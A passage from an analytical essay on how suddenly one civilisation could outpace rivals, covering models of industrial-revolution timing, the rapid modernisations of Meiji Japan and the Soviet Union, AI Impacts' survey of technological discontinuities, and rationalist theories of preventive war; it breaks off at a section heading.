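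Taken at face value, the formula supports the claim that similar societies could industrialise at very different times. If two human-like species both industrialised within their first 300,000 years, which is about how long modern humans have existed, and each had to complete six hard steps, they would do so about 40,000 years apart on average. Counting instead from the start of farming, some 10,000 years ago, the average gap would be about 1,300 years. With a single hard step, the gaps would be 100,000 and 3,300 years, so having more steps makes the timing more regular.

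But the steps don't fit the model well. The model treats them as independent events with a fixed chance per year. Most of Naudé's steps come from a theory in which each makes the next more likely, because more people have more ideas and better technology makes education more worthwhile. That would bring the arrival dates closer together. At least one step, the point at which higher incomes began to go with fewer births, also seems to come after the Industrial Revolution. England's population grew rapidly after 1760, and Bouscasse and colleagues date this step to the late nineteenth century.

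The number six does not come from the data either. Naudé fits a simple power of time to existing estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700 and gets an exponent of 0.6. Naudé then concludes that the estimates are unreliable and constructs a new series with an exponent of six. Yet at the dates given for comparison, the two series are never more than about 12% apart, which is tiny for guesses about ancient economies. The exponents differ so much mainly because the new series adds the growth to a fixed starting level and the regression does not, so neither exponent shows the number of steps.

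Naudé's starting date of about 1700 comes from a separate calculation that does not use the number of steps. Naudé looked for the level of world output above which the yearly figures best fit a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones, and found that it was the output of 1700. The date agrees well enough with the economic histories above and with occupational records, cited by Naudé, that show the main shift from farming into manufacturing in the seventeenth century. But a series that grows at a steady percentage rate has a similar distribution, so the fit is weak evidence that something new began in that year.

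More fundamentally, there is only one history to study. If the revolution were a single random event with a constant chance of happening each year, its arrival after 300,000 years would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average wait of anything from about 80,000 years to 12 million. Countries that industrialised later add almost no evidence, since they copied the first. And nobody can count the societies that would have industrialised on their own a few centuries later if Britain had not done so first.

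The Americas are the closest thing to a second trial of how technology develops. Their people developed farming, cities and writing with almost no contact with Eurasia for more than ten thousand years. In 1492 they still had no iron smelting, which had been widespread in Eurasia for about two thousand years. So two human populations can end up millennia apart in technology. But the continents also differed in size, climate and the animals available for farm work, and one comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from luck.

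Naudé also concludes that the Industrial Revolution may be a "Great Filter", a stage that almost no civilisation survives, because the growth it sets off destroys the conditions that growth depends on. If so, this could explain the Fermi paradox without assuming that some civilisations hunt down others.

### One accelerating curve

Over a longer period, the case for doubting the timing depends on the pattern of world growth. If growth has been speeding up along a single curve for ten thousand years, the Industrial Revolution was the part where the curve became steep, and something like it was due. If growth has instead moved through a few distinct stages, the revolution was a switch from one stage to the next.

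Michael Kremer proposed the single curve in 1993. The idea is that more people produce more ideas, better ideas support more people, and so growth feeds on itself. David Roodman gives the general form in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020):

g = s·y^B,

where y is the size of the population or the economy, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. Kremer found a B of about 1 for population, which means that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates a B of 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. For any B above zero, the solution is

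y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B),

which becomes infinite at a finite date, T.

In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to this equation and put T at around 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the curve must fail at some point, and it may already have. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report also for Open Philanthropy, suggests this is because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people in the late nineteenth century, which broke the loop. Whether AI could restore it is an open question.

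The model's random shocks matter more here than its infinity. Roodman ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In one of the twenty runs he plotted, the economy took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. Every run used the same equation and starting point, so random shocks alone were enough to move an industrial revolution by eight thousand years in the model.

This makes the timing hard to predict, but it does not make a take-off likely at any particular moment. If take-offs were spread evenly over those eight thousand years, the chance of one falling within a given 200-year wait would be 2.5%. In the worked examples from Ou's model, jumps began to change the outcome only when their chance passed about 16%. A civilisation that could see signs of a coming take-off, such as England's coal mines in 1700, would have evidence for a higher estimate.

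Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a break in the curve. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data. These three results together suggest that the nineteenth century departed from the long-run pattern.

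### Or a series of modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output as growing at three steady rates in succession.

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

To join two modes with sizes x and y, Hanson uses the formula

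C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

A large value of *a* means a sharp switch between modes, and a small value means a gradual blend. The best fit for the change from hunting to farming is 2.4, which is fairly sharp, probably because the two ways of life competed for the same land. The best fit for the change from farming to industry is 0.094, which is very gradual. So even in a model made of distinct stages, the Industrial Revolution is a smooth transition that takes centuries. A second version of the model, which adds the modes together, needs an extra mode to cover the same period, with a doubling time of 58 years from 1730 and 15 years from 1903.

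Hanson's formula has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, though his formula has more parameters to adjust. It implies that world output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but according to Roodman's figures, output took the full 19 years to double once.

Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may have taken so long to appear because it needs an economy of a certain minimum size. Societies could then make the change centuries apart even if luck played no part, because slow growth turns small differences into long delays. If farming economies double every 909 years, two that differ in size by 10% will reach the same threshold about 125 years apart. If one of them needs to be twice as large, for example because its coal is harder to reach, it will get there about nine centuries later than it otherwise would.

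### What the ancient data can support

Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell these histories apart. As far as Garfinkel could determine, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Recent archaeological estimates are better grounded, but they do not clearly show growth accelerating before modern times, and the best of them fit the single curve slightly worse than the alternative. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that rise at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does.

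A small error in the estimates of early world output could change whether the farming era looks like a steady plateau or a clear acceleration. The estimates Naudé uses rise from $247 billion in the year 1 to $583 billion in 1500, a doubling time of about 1,200 years. If the first figure is too low by a factor of 1.5, the doubling time becomes about 2,300 years, and if it is too high by the same factor, about 820.

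Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that bad data weaken both sides' arguments. He argued that without the ancient figures, the remaining record, from about 1500 on, shows growth speeding up more or less continuously. He also argued that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters and needs stronger evidence to justify them. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above zero gives accelerating growth. But Roodman also accepted that the accelerations may have come in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

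Christiano is right that the noise removes evidence on both sides, but it weakens the case for a single curve more when someone uses that curve to argue that the Industrial Revolution was due. That argument requires growth to have been accelerating before 1500, and the numbers for that period are mostly guesswork.

Even a switch between modes would not have to come without warning. According to Hanson, the new mode exists on a small scale long before it is large enough to affect the total, and it can be recognised because it already grows at the future rate. His candidate is science. Since about 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double, the number of scientific journals has doubled roughly every 15 years. Someone who could read the journals might have suspected that faster growth was coming. The size of the economy alone, which is more than Liu's civilisations can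 usually see of one another, would have given very little evidence of it.

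## What do rapid modernisations such as Japan's and the Soviet Union's show?

Several countries have industrialised much faster than Britain did. Japan had an army of 10,000 men in 1867 and defeated Russia in 1905. The Soviet Union was a largely peasant country in 1928 and tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Both were cases of catch-up growth, in which a country grows rapidly by adopting technology already in use elsewhere, so their speed compared with Britain's is weaker evidence for Liu's technological explosion than it seems.

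The table adds two later rises in East Asia. The figures for Japanese output come from *How did Japan catch-up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025), and the Soviet range comes from estimates collected in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000). The size of Japan's early army comes from *The Russian Army and the Japanese War* (Kuropatkin, 1909). General Kuropatkin had a reputation to defend, because he was Russia's war minister from 1898 and then commanded its army in defeat.

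| Country | Years taken | Growth in output | Armed forces at the start | Armed forces at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1868–1905 | 37 | 45% per head (1874–1909) | 10,000 men | About 140,000 men in peacetime, and a modern fleet |
| Soviet Union, 1928–50 | 22 | Between 1.7-fold and 8.4-fold | A large army with almost no tanks | The army that had beaten Germany, and an atomic bomb |
| Japan, 1955–70 | 15 | 3.5-fold per head | A small defensive force | A small defensive force |
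| China, 1978–2012 | 34 | About 10% a year, by official figures | A huge, poorly equipped army with some nuclear weapons | A much better equipped one, with a first aircraft carrier |

### Japan's army outgrew its economy

Japan's early growth was slower than historians used to think. Angus Maddison's figures, long the standard ones, show output per head rising by 72% between 1874 and 1909. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Japan was already a third richer in 1874 than Maddison thought, and they put the rise at 45%, or about 1.1% a year. Japan began to catch up with Britain only after 1890, and by 1909 its output per head was only a third of Britain's. It fell further behind the United States throughout the period.

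The army grew much faster. Its peacetime strength rose about fourteenfold between 1867 and 1903. In April 1896 the emperor publicly decreed that the army would double in seven years, and the expansion finished on time. If the army exactly doubled in those years, it had previously doubled about every ten years, so in 1903 it was about three years ahead of its old trend, which is a very small discontinuity.

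A rival who followed only Japan's national income would have missed most of this. According to Kuropatkin, military spending rose from a little over £2 million a year in 1893–95 to £13.3 million in 1900. The indemnity that China paid after losing a war to Japan in 1895 helped fund the increase. A government that moves money and men into its army can raise its military strength many times faster than its economy grows.

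### How fast did the Soviet Union grow?

According to official Soviet figures, national income rose 8.4-fold between 1928 and 1950, doubling about every seven years. Most Western estimates are between 2.3-fold and 2.5-fold, with a doubling time of 17 or 18 years. The Russian economist Grigorii Khanin estimated a rise of only 1.7-fold, with a doubling time of 28 years. All these averages include the destruction of the Second World War.

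Much of the gap comes from the way Soviet statisticians priced new products. They valued all output at 1926/27 prices, but a new model of tractor had no price from that year. They usually used the price from its first months of production, when costs were high, and kept it after mass production had made the tractor cheap. General inflation also pushed up the starting prices of later products. Factory managers did not want to correct this, because planners rewarded them for meeting targets in roubles. Harrison estimates that by 1955 these methods had inflated the official growth of industrial output by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

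Even with honest statistics, estimates of Soviet growth depend on which year's prices are used. Abram Bergson, an American economist, found that national income rose 2.75-fold between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, but only 1.62-fold at 1937 prices. The goods whose output grew fastest also became relatively cheaper, so they counted for much more at the earlier prices.

The lowest estimate isn't necessarily the best one, either. Harrison argues that the official figures for machinery before the war were roughly right and may have been too low. The official figures show a tenfold rise by 1937, while the most careful Western figures, which cover only civilian machinery, imply a thirteenfold rise. Machinery matters more to a nervous neighbour than national income does, because a country that can make tractors and machine tools can also learn to make tanks. During the war, Soviet defence production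 reached 3.9 times its 1940 level within four years.

The Soviet economy as a whole grew very fast between 1928 and 1940 without much of a discontinuity, although industries such as machine tools may well have had one. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that output per head grew by 80% over those years, while the production of machine tools rose twentyfold. But part of the 80% was recovery. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) reports that revolution and civil war had left output per head 63% below its 1913 level by 1921, and that it had still not fully recovered in 1928. It returned to the trend of the tsarist years only in the late 1930s.

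Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms so that it could take their grain and move workers into factories. A famine followed in 1932–33, and historians estimate that it killed between 5 million and 10.8 million people. Zhuravskaya and colleagues add the midpoint of that range to political executions, deaths in the labour camps and deaths in the famine of 1946, and get a total of about 11.7 million deaths under Stalin, not counting the war. Industrialisation did not cause all of these deaths, but collectivisation was part of the industrial plan. On the older Western estimates, consumption per head did not return to its 1928 level until around 1950.

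Economists disagree about whether gentler policies would have done as well as Stalin's. In the models that Zhuravskaya and colleagues review, Russia would have grown faster with the policies and productivity growth of interwar Japan than it did under Stalin. Another method uses other countries' growth to project how Russia would have grown without the 1917 revolution. In these projections, Russia is generally poorer at the end of the 1930s than the Soviet Union actually was.

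### What a latecomer can borrow

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backwardness has advantages. A latecomer can buy or copy the best machines without repeating the experiments that produced them, so the further behind it starts, the more it can adopt and the faster it can grow once it begins. It also needs stronger institutions to raise money for industry. In his account, British firms largely financed themselves, German firms relied on banks, and in Russia the state provided the finance. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he accepted "in some broad sense" Marx's remark that advanced countries show the others their future, and gave the example of Germany following England.

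Japan relied at first on foreigners. Its government employed thousands of them, according to *The oyatoi gaikokujin (御雇い外国人) and the Modernization of the Educational System*, and kept them under Japanese control. The historian Robert Schwantes describes how they trained Japanese counterparts, who then replaced them. Japan also gave students grants to study abroad. By 1873 these grants took up about 18% of the education ministry's budget, according to *Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan*, and the government switched to loans.

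Japan also borrowed institutions. French instructors trained its first modern troops, who wore French-style uniforms. After Germany defeated France in 1871, Japan turned to German instructors and methods of organisation.

The Soviet Union bought foreign machines and then learned to make its own. One of its first mass-produced tractors was a copy of a Ford, and the next was a copy of another American model that was twice as heavy and powerful.

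Some of the gains came from moving workers out of farming, which needed no new invention. In 1928, according to figures from Zhuravskaya and colleagues, farming employed 87% of Soviet workers but produced only 48% of output, so the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. Moving a tenth of the workforce out of farming would raise total output by about a third if those workers became as productive as the people already working outside it. A country can only do this until it runs out of surplus farm workers.

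A country does not grow rapidly just because it is behind. The Russian Empire could copy the same foreign machines, yet its output per head fell from 35% of the American level in 1860 to 22% in 1913.

### Growth without anyone to copy

These countries are weak evidence that an isolated society could leap past everyone else, because none of them was isolated while it was growing fast. Japan makes an unusually good comparison because its rulers tightly restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries before the 1850s. Between 1600 and 1846, Japan's output per head rose by only 35%, and dropped from 67% to 33% of the British level. At that rate, doubling would have taken over 500 years. After the country opened, doubling took about 65 years, and between 1955 and 1970 it took about eight. Other things changed too, including the government, and the earlier isolation was never complete,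 but Japan did grow far more slowly when it had less to copy.

Catch-up growth also tends to slow as a country approaches the leaders. Japan reached 81% of American output per head in 1990 but had slipped to 73% by 2008. Soviet output per head grew 3.4% a year in the 1950s but 0.7% a year in the 1980s, when the country was still far behind. The United States is at least one important exception. It caught up with Britain, then kept growing faster and became the new leader. This took several decades, other countries could see it happening, and the United States had access to European science throughout.

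Hidden civilisations in Liu's dark forest have nobody to copy. Contact could change that, because even a friendly message from a stronger civilisation might teach a weaker one some physics, or at least show it which machines are possible. Catch-up growth therefore gives strong civilisations a reason to keep quiet around weak ones, but it gives much less support to the fear that a weak civilisation will leap ahead on its own.

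### Closing a fourfold gap

Suppose the leader's output is four times the follower's. The follower doubles its output every 10 years, and the leader doubles every 35. Each year the follower gains 1/10 − 1/35 of a doubling on the leader, and it has to gain two doublings to draw level. The time this takes is

t = log₂(4) / (1/10 − 1/35) = 28 years.

In those 28 years the follower grows about sevenfold and the leader by about 1.7 times.

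These rates are realistic. Between 1955 and 1970, output per head doubled about every eight years in Japan and every 33 years in Britain, and Japan rose from 35% of the British level to 90%. South Korea began a similar long boom in the 1960s, as did China after its reforms of 1978. China's official growth rate of about 10% a year implies a doubling every seven years. Maddison's lower estimate of about 8% for the first 25 years of reform implies a doubling every nine years. China's armed forces also did some catching up, and their first aircraft carrier, a refitted Soviet hull, entered service in 2012. Post-war Japan spent very little of its new wealth on weapons, because it had renounced war in its constitution and relied on American protection.

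Catching up in 28 years is very fast by historical standards, but it gives the leader time to watch, rearm, find allies or restrict exports. How much of that time it can use depends on when it notices. If a new defence takes ten years to build, the leader has to start while its output is still about 1.6 times the follower's. If it starts worrying only when its lead is down to 25%, it has four and a half years left. A leader that notices late may mistake steady growth for a jump.

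### What Russia counted and what it missed

Japan and the Soviet Union were both open about their aims. Japan's new government of 1868 committed itself to a policy of "wealthy country/strong military", as the economist Carl Mosk translates it. Soviet leaders said they wanted to catch up with the advanced capitalist countries and then surpass them, according to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*.

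Russia also watched Japan's forces grow. Kuropatkin recalls that Russians reported every new warship and infantry division, and that the general staff revised a handbook on the Japanese army each year. The staff nevertheless expected Japan to have little more than 400,000 men available. Japan officially counted about 555,000 killed, wounded and sick. Kuropatkin inferred from the published casualty rate that more than 1.5 million Japanese had served against Russia. His figure must include men whom Japan trained after the war began, but the staff's estimate was clearly much too low.

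The handbook's largest mistake was leaving out reserve units completely. In 1903 Colonel Adabash visited Japan and sent back important and accurate information about them, but a senior staff officer dismissed it because it contradicted the reports of Russia's previous military attaché. Some months later the naval attaché, Captain Rusin, sent very similar information, also accurate, and the chief of staff did not believe him either.

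Russian contempt for the Japanese made this worse. One supposed expert in Vladivostok declared before the war that a Russian soldier was worth three Japanese, and naval planners wrote in 1903 that the Japanese could not possibly beat the Russian fleet. Kuropatkin says he thought better of the Japanese, and after visiting Japan in 1903 he reported that its army was fully equal to those of Europe. But he admits he still underestimated how long a war would last.

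Most of this was surprise about a capability that already existed. If the rise had been sudden, even accurate reports from a year or two earlier would have shown a weak country. Russia, however, already had accurate reports of Japan's strength in its own files.

Some of the change did come during the war. Japanese regulations did not recommend night attacks, but the army soon found that they worked and used them often. Japan also formed many new units while Russia was still bringing up its troops. The railway across Siberia could carry only about three military trains a day at the start, and half of the planned reinforcements took five months to arrive. Kuropatkin believed that two or three more years of steady work on the railway, the fleet and the fortresses would have left Japan with little chance, though Russia had already had more than thirty years to do that work.

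Germany made a similar mistake about Soviet reserves. In August 1941, seven weeks after the invasion, Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Many of these divisions were new, so the Soviet army was growing quickly, but it was growing by calling up men it had trained in peacetime.

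Rivals can also see a rise that isn't happening, or expect a real one to last longer than it does. Anyone who projected the official Soviet figures forward in 1950 would have expected national income to grow sevenfold by 1970. Western estimates for the same years pointed to little more than a doubling.

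## How often does a technology break sharply from its trend?

Smooth growth in a country's output can hide a leap in a single technology, such as a weapon. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, searched for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By 2020 the group had examined 38 trends, from ship size to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found ten events that each put a technology clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

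### Counting in years

AI Impacts measures each discontinuity by the years of earlier progress it was worth, minus the time that actually passed. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2% a year and then becomes ten times better within one year. At the old rate, a tenfold gain would have taken

ln(10) / ln(1.02) ≈ 116 years,

so the discontinuity is about 115 years. The group records anything above ten years and calls it large if it reaches a hundred.

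The same leap represents fewer years of progress if the technology was already improving faster. If it had been improving by 40% a year, a tenfold gain would equal less than seven years of progress at that rate, too little to be recorded as a sharp break from the trend. A rival might still find the leap just as hard to respond to.

The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on the shape of the old trend. A technology that stands at 100 and has recently gained about two units a year might be growing by 2% a year or by a fixed amount. A leap to 1,000 equals about 116 years of progress at 2% a year, or 450 years if the amount is fixed. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers normally assumed one of these two shapes and chose between them by judgement.

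For the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, the size of the jump depends heavily on these choices. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that reflects this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Nuño Sempere's independent check in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* used length instead of weight. It put the discontinuity at 41 years, because the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors and a longer one did not appear until 1899.

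### What the search found

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for graphs with abrupt jumps. They kept cases for which they could find data, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

Of the 38 trends studied, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years' progress. There were 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them over a hundred years. Many are unremarkable because the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that almost any new point would have missed the best guess. A researcher therefore judged which ones clearly departed from an established trend and labeled those "robust". Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also over a hundred years. These 14 came from ten events, some of which broke more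 than one record, and fell in 12 of the 38 trends.

The table lists the ten events with AI Impacts' estimates of their size. Most of the qualifications come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the project's main authors.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | After a century of pyramids, the record stood for nearly 4,000 years |
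| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | 11 or 13 on an accelerating curve |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed within weeks |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had already shown that it was possible |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an artificial object | 227 | Earlier gunmakers may have had no use for such height |
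| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft had been improving since 1903 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Bridge spans had never grown smoothly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 | Over 3,000 on other versions of the trend |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Predictable from the progress of rockets |
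| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for conduction without resistance | 140 | Followed a related discovery in 1986 |

Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

### Nuclear weapons

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the energy of TNT per kilogram to about twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. On these rounded figures, energy per kilogram had doubled about every 500 years, and the bomb added just over 11 doublings at once, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

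The cost figures look completely different. The table gives costs in 2014 dollars, and its last row comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a postwar study of the bombing's effects.

| Measure | Ordinary explosives | First atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, relative to TNT | About 2 | About 4,500 |
| Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT | $10,400 | $16,800 |
| B-29 bombers needed for the damage at Nagasaki | 125 | 1 |

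The energy in an atomic bomb was, if anything, more expensive than the energy in TNT. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000. These numbers are all rough, because the price of a bomb comes from a pilot's answer to an admiral who asked about it just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the other parts of an ordinary bomb. But they don't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

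A bomb's energy is also a poor guide to the damage it does. The Survey estimated that 1,200 tons of ordinary bombs would have done about as much damage at Nagasaki as an atomic bomb with the energy of some 20,000 tons of TNT. If those ordinary bombs had been pure TNT, the explosive would have cost about $12 million, against $335 million for the atomic bomb. But this comparison leaves out the 124 extra bombers needed to carry the ordinary bombs. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that planes and crews seem to have been much more expensive than the bombs they carried, so the cost of destroying a city may have fallen sharply. Nobody has compiled a long enough series of these costs to say how many years of progress that fall would represent.

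For a country under attack, the number of bombers the attacker needs matters more than the price of explosives. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) pointed out that TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city just as effectively as an atomic bomb. He thought the new weapon's main effect was to "concentrate the violence in terms of time". A campaign that needs hundreds of bombers gives the defender weeks or months to shoot some of them down, move factories and evacuate people, while an attack by a single plane leaves almost no time to respond.

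Nuclear weapons were also hard to foresee. According to Grace, even physicists did not generally think them possible until a few years before the first explosion. By the time anyone took the idea seriously, it was already worth a huge investment, so governments did not go through a long period of building small, weak bombs and slowly improving them. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum mass of material to work. AI Impacts puts more weight on the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei.

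The atomic bomb was also unusual in being useful from its first version. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), the first version of a new technology has little practical value in most cases. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. A rival can use that early period to prepare. The bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception, because its makers were working in secret with very scarce material and needed something they could use in war straight away.

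### The telegraph and penicillin

The first transatlantic telegraph cable broke from its trend as clearly as the bomb did, but had a much smaller immediate effect. Until 1858 the quickest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At the rate ships had been getting faster, that improvement would have taken 2,085 years. But a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable soon stopped working. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015 on a broader measure, the amount of information multiplied by the distance it travels.

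Penicillin is at least as famous, but when the researchers looked at syphilis, one of its main early uses, they could not find the break in trend they expected. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked about as well for patients who took it. Penicillin was much less unpleasant, so more patients were likely to complete the treatment. Grace looked only briefly at the overall burden of treatment, including side effects, and found that it had already been falling very quickly. The syphilis findings do not rule out a break in the treatment of other infections.

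### When breaks happen

Most of the discontinuities were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities that people may value but that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six other trends measured how well a product did its main job, and they had only two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. This is probably because people find small gains as they become available when many of them are trying to improve something. A size record may stand until someone rich and determined decides to break it. Korzekwa says the methods and materials for many of the ships and buildings already existed.

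Other breaks occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record flew at 288 knots. Rockets had been improving for years without affecting the transatlantic record because none could fly far enough. The first that could was certain to break the record by a huge margin, and it cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this. The superconductor of 1987 was much harder to predict, since physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the new material worked at over 90.

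Progress also tended to be faster after a break. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a rival who sees a weak first version of a new technology may have less time to act than its weakness suggests.

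### A less selective sample

The researchers sought out discontinuities, so the share of trends in which they found them is a poor guide to technology in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, because some of the data cover only short periods and may miss earlier breaks.

Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in sudden progress. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities were big, including those in aviation, radar and printing. Sempere guessed that a third of these twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four out of 50, or 8%, far below the 32% of trends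 in which AI Impacts found a large, robust break.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two lists had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, all large and robust. At that rate, about five of Sempere's twelve would pass, or 10% of the sample. The agreement is encouraging but rests on very few cases. Sempere also relied on personal judgement, mostly after reading a Wikipedia article, and thinks AI Impacts is too strict about old technologies with poor records, such as printing. AI Impacts found that book prices fell sharply after the printing press but had fallen by a similar amount not long before, perhaps because paper had replaced parchment.

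A different objection is that progress may look smooth on a graph drawn afterwards, once people know which quantity to plot, though nobody was plotting it at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. A reader of Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous "from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs". European shipbuilders had improved their vessels over centuries, but to people who had never seen the earlier ones, the large ships appeared suddenly.

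### From broken records to changes in power

AI Impacts found an average of one large, robust discontinuity per trend every thousand years. If discontinuities arrived at random at that rate, a given trend would have about a 1% chance of one in the next ten years and an 18% chance in the next 200. Two hundred years is roughly the delay between civilisations 100 light-years apart. In the worked examples from Ou's model, jumps began to change the outcome once their probability exceeded about 16%.

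The two percentages measure different things, though. Ou's is the chance that a harmless neighbour becomes able to destroy others, and few of the ten breaks gave anyone that kind of power. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could hit Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Only nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles clearly made one country much more dangerous to another, and the missiles did so mainly because they could carry nuclear warheads.

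Even if sharp breaks are rare in any one technology, a rival has many technologies, and a break in one of them might be enough to produce a decisive weapon. If a hundred independent trends each broke once in a thousand years, one of them would break every ten years on average. Nobody knows how many trends could produce such a weapon, so the rate for a single trend isn't enough to estimate the chance that a rival makes a dangerous jump.

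A rival can also be dangerous without a discontinuity. By the measure used here, the Japanese army of 1903 was about three years ahead of its old trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity, but two years later it had beaten Russia.

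## When does an expected shift in power lead to preventive war?

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, notes that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. Stronger states often let a rival rise. Russia, for example, watched Japan's army grow for decades without attacking.

One reason is that war is expensive. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both would do better to split the province equally. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders fail to reach such a deal, and gave two main answers.

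One cause of war is hidden information. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, when Japan's leaders knew far more about their own army than Russia's leaders did. Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but it couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans.

The other is a commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. It may sincerely offer generous terms for the next fifty years, but once it is stronger it can demand terms better for itself, and no court can stop it. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

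This reason to attack doesn't depend on Liu's chain of suspicion. Fearon's states understand each other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

### A condition for attacking

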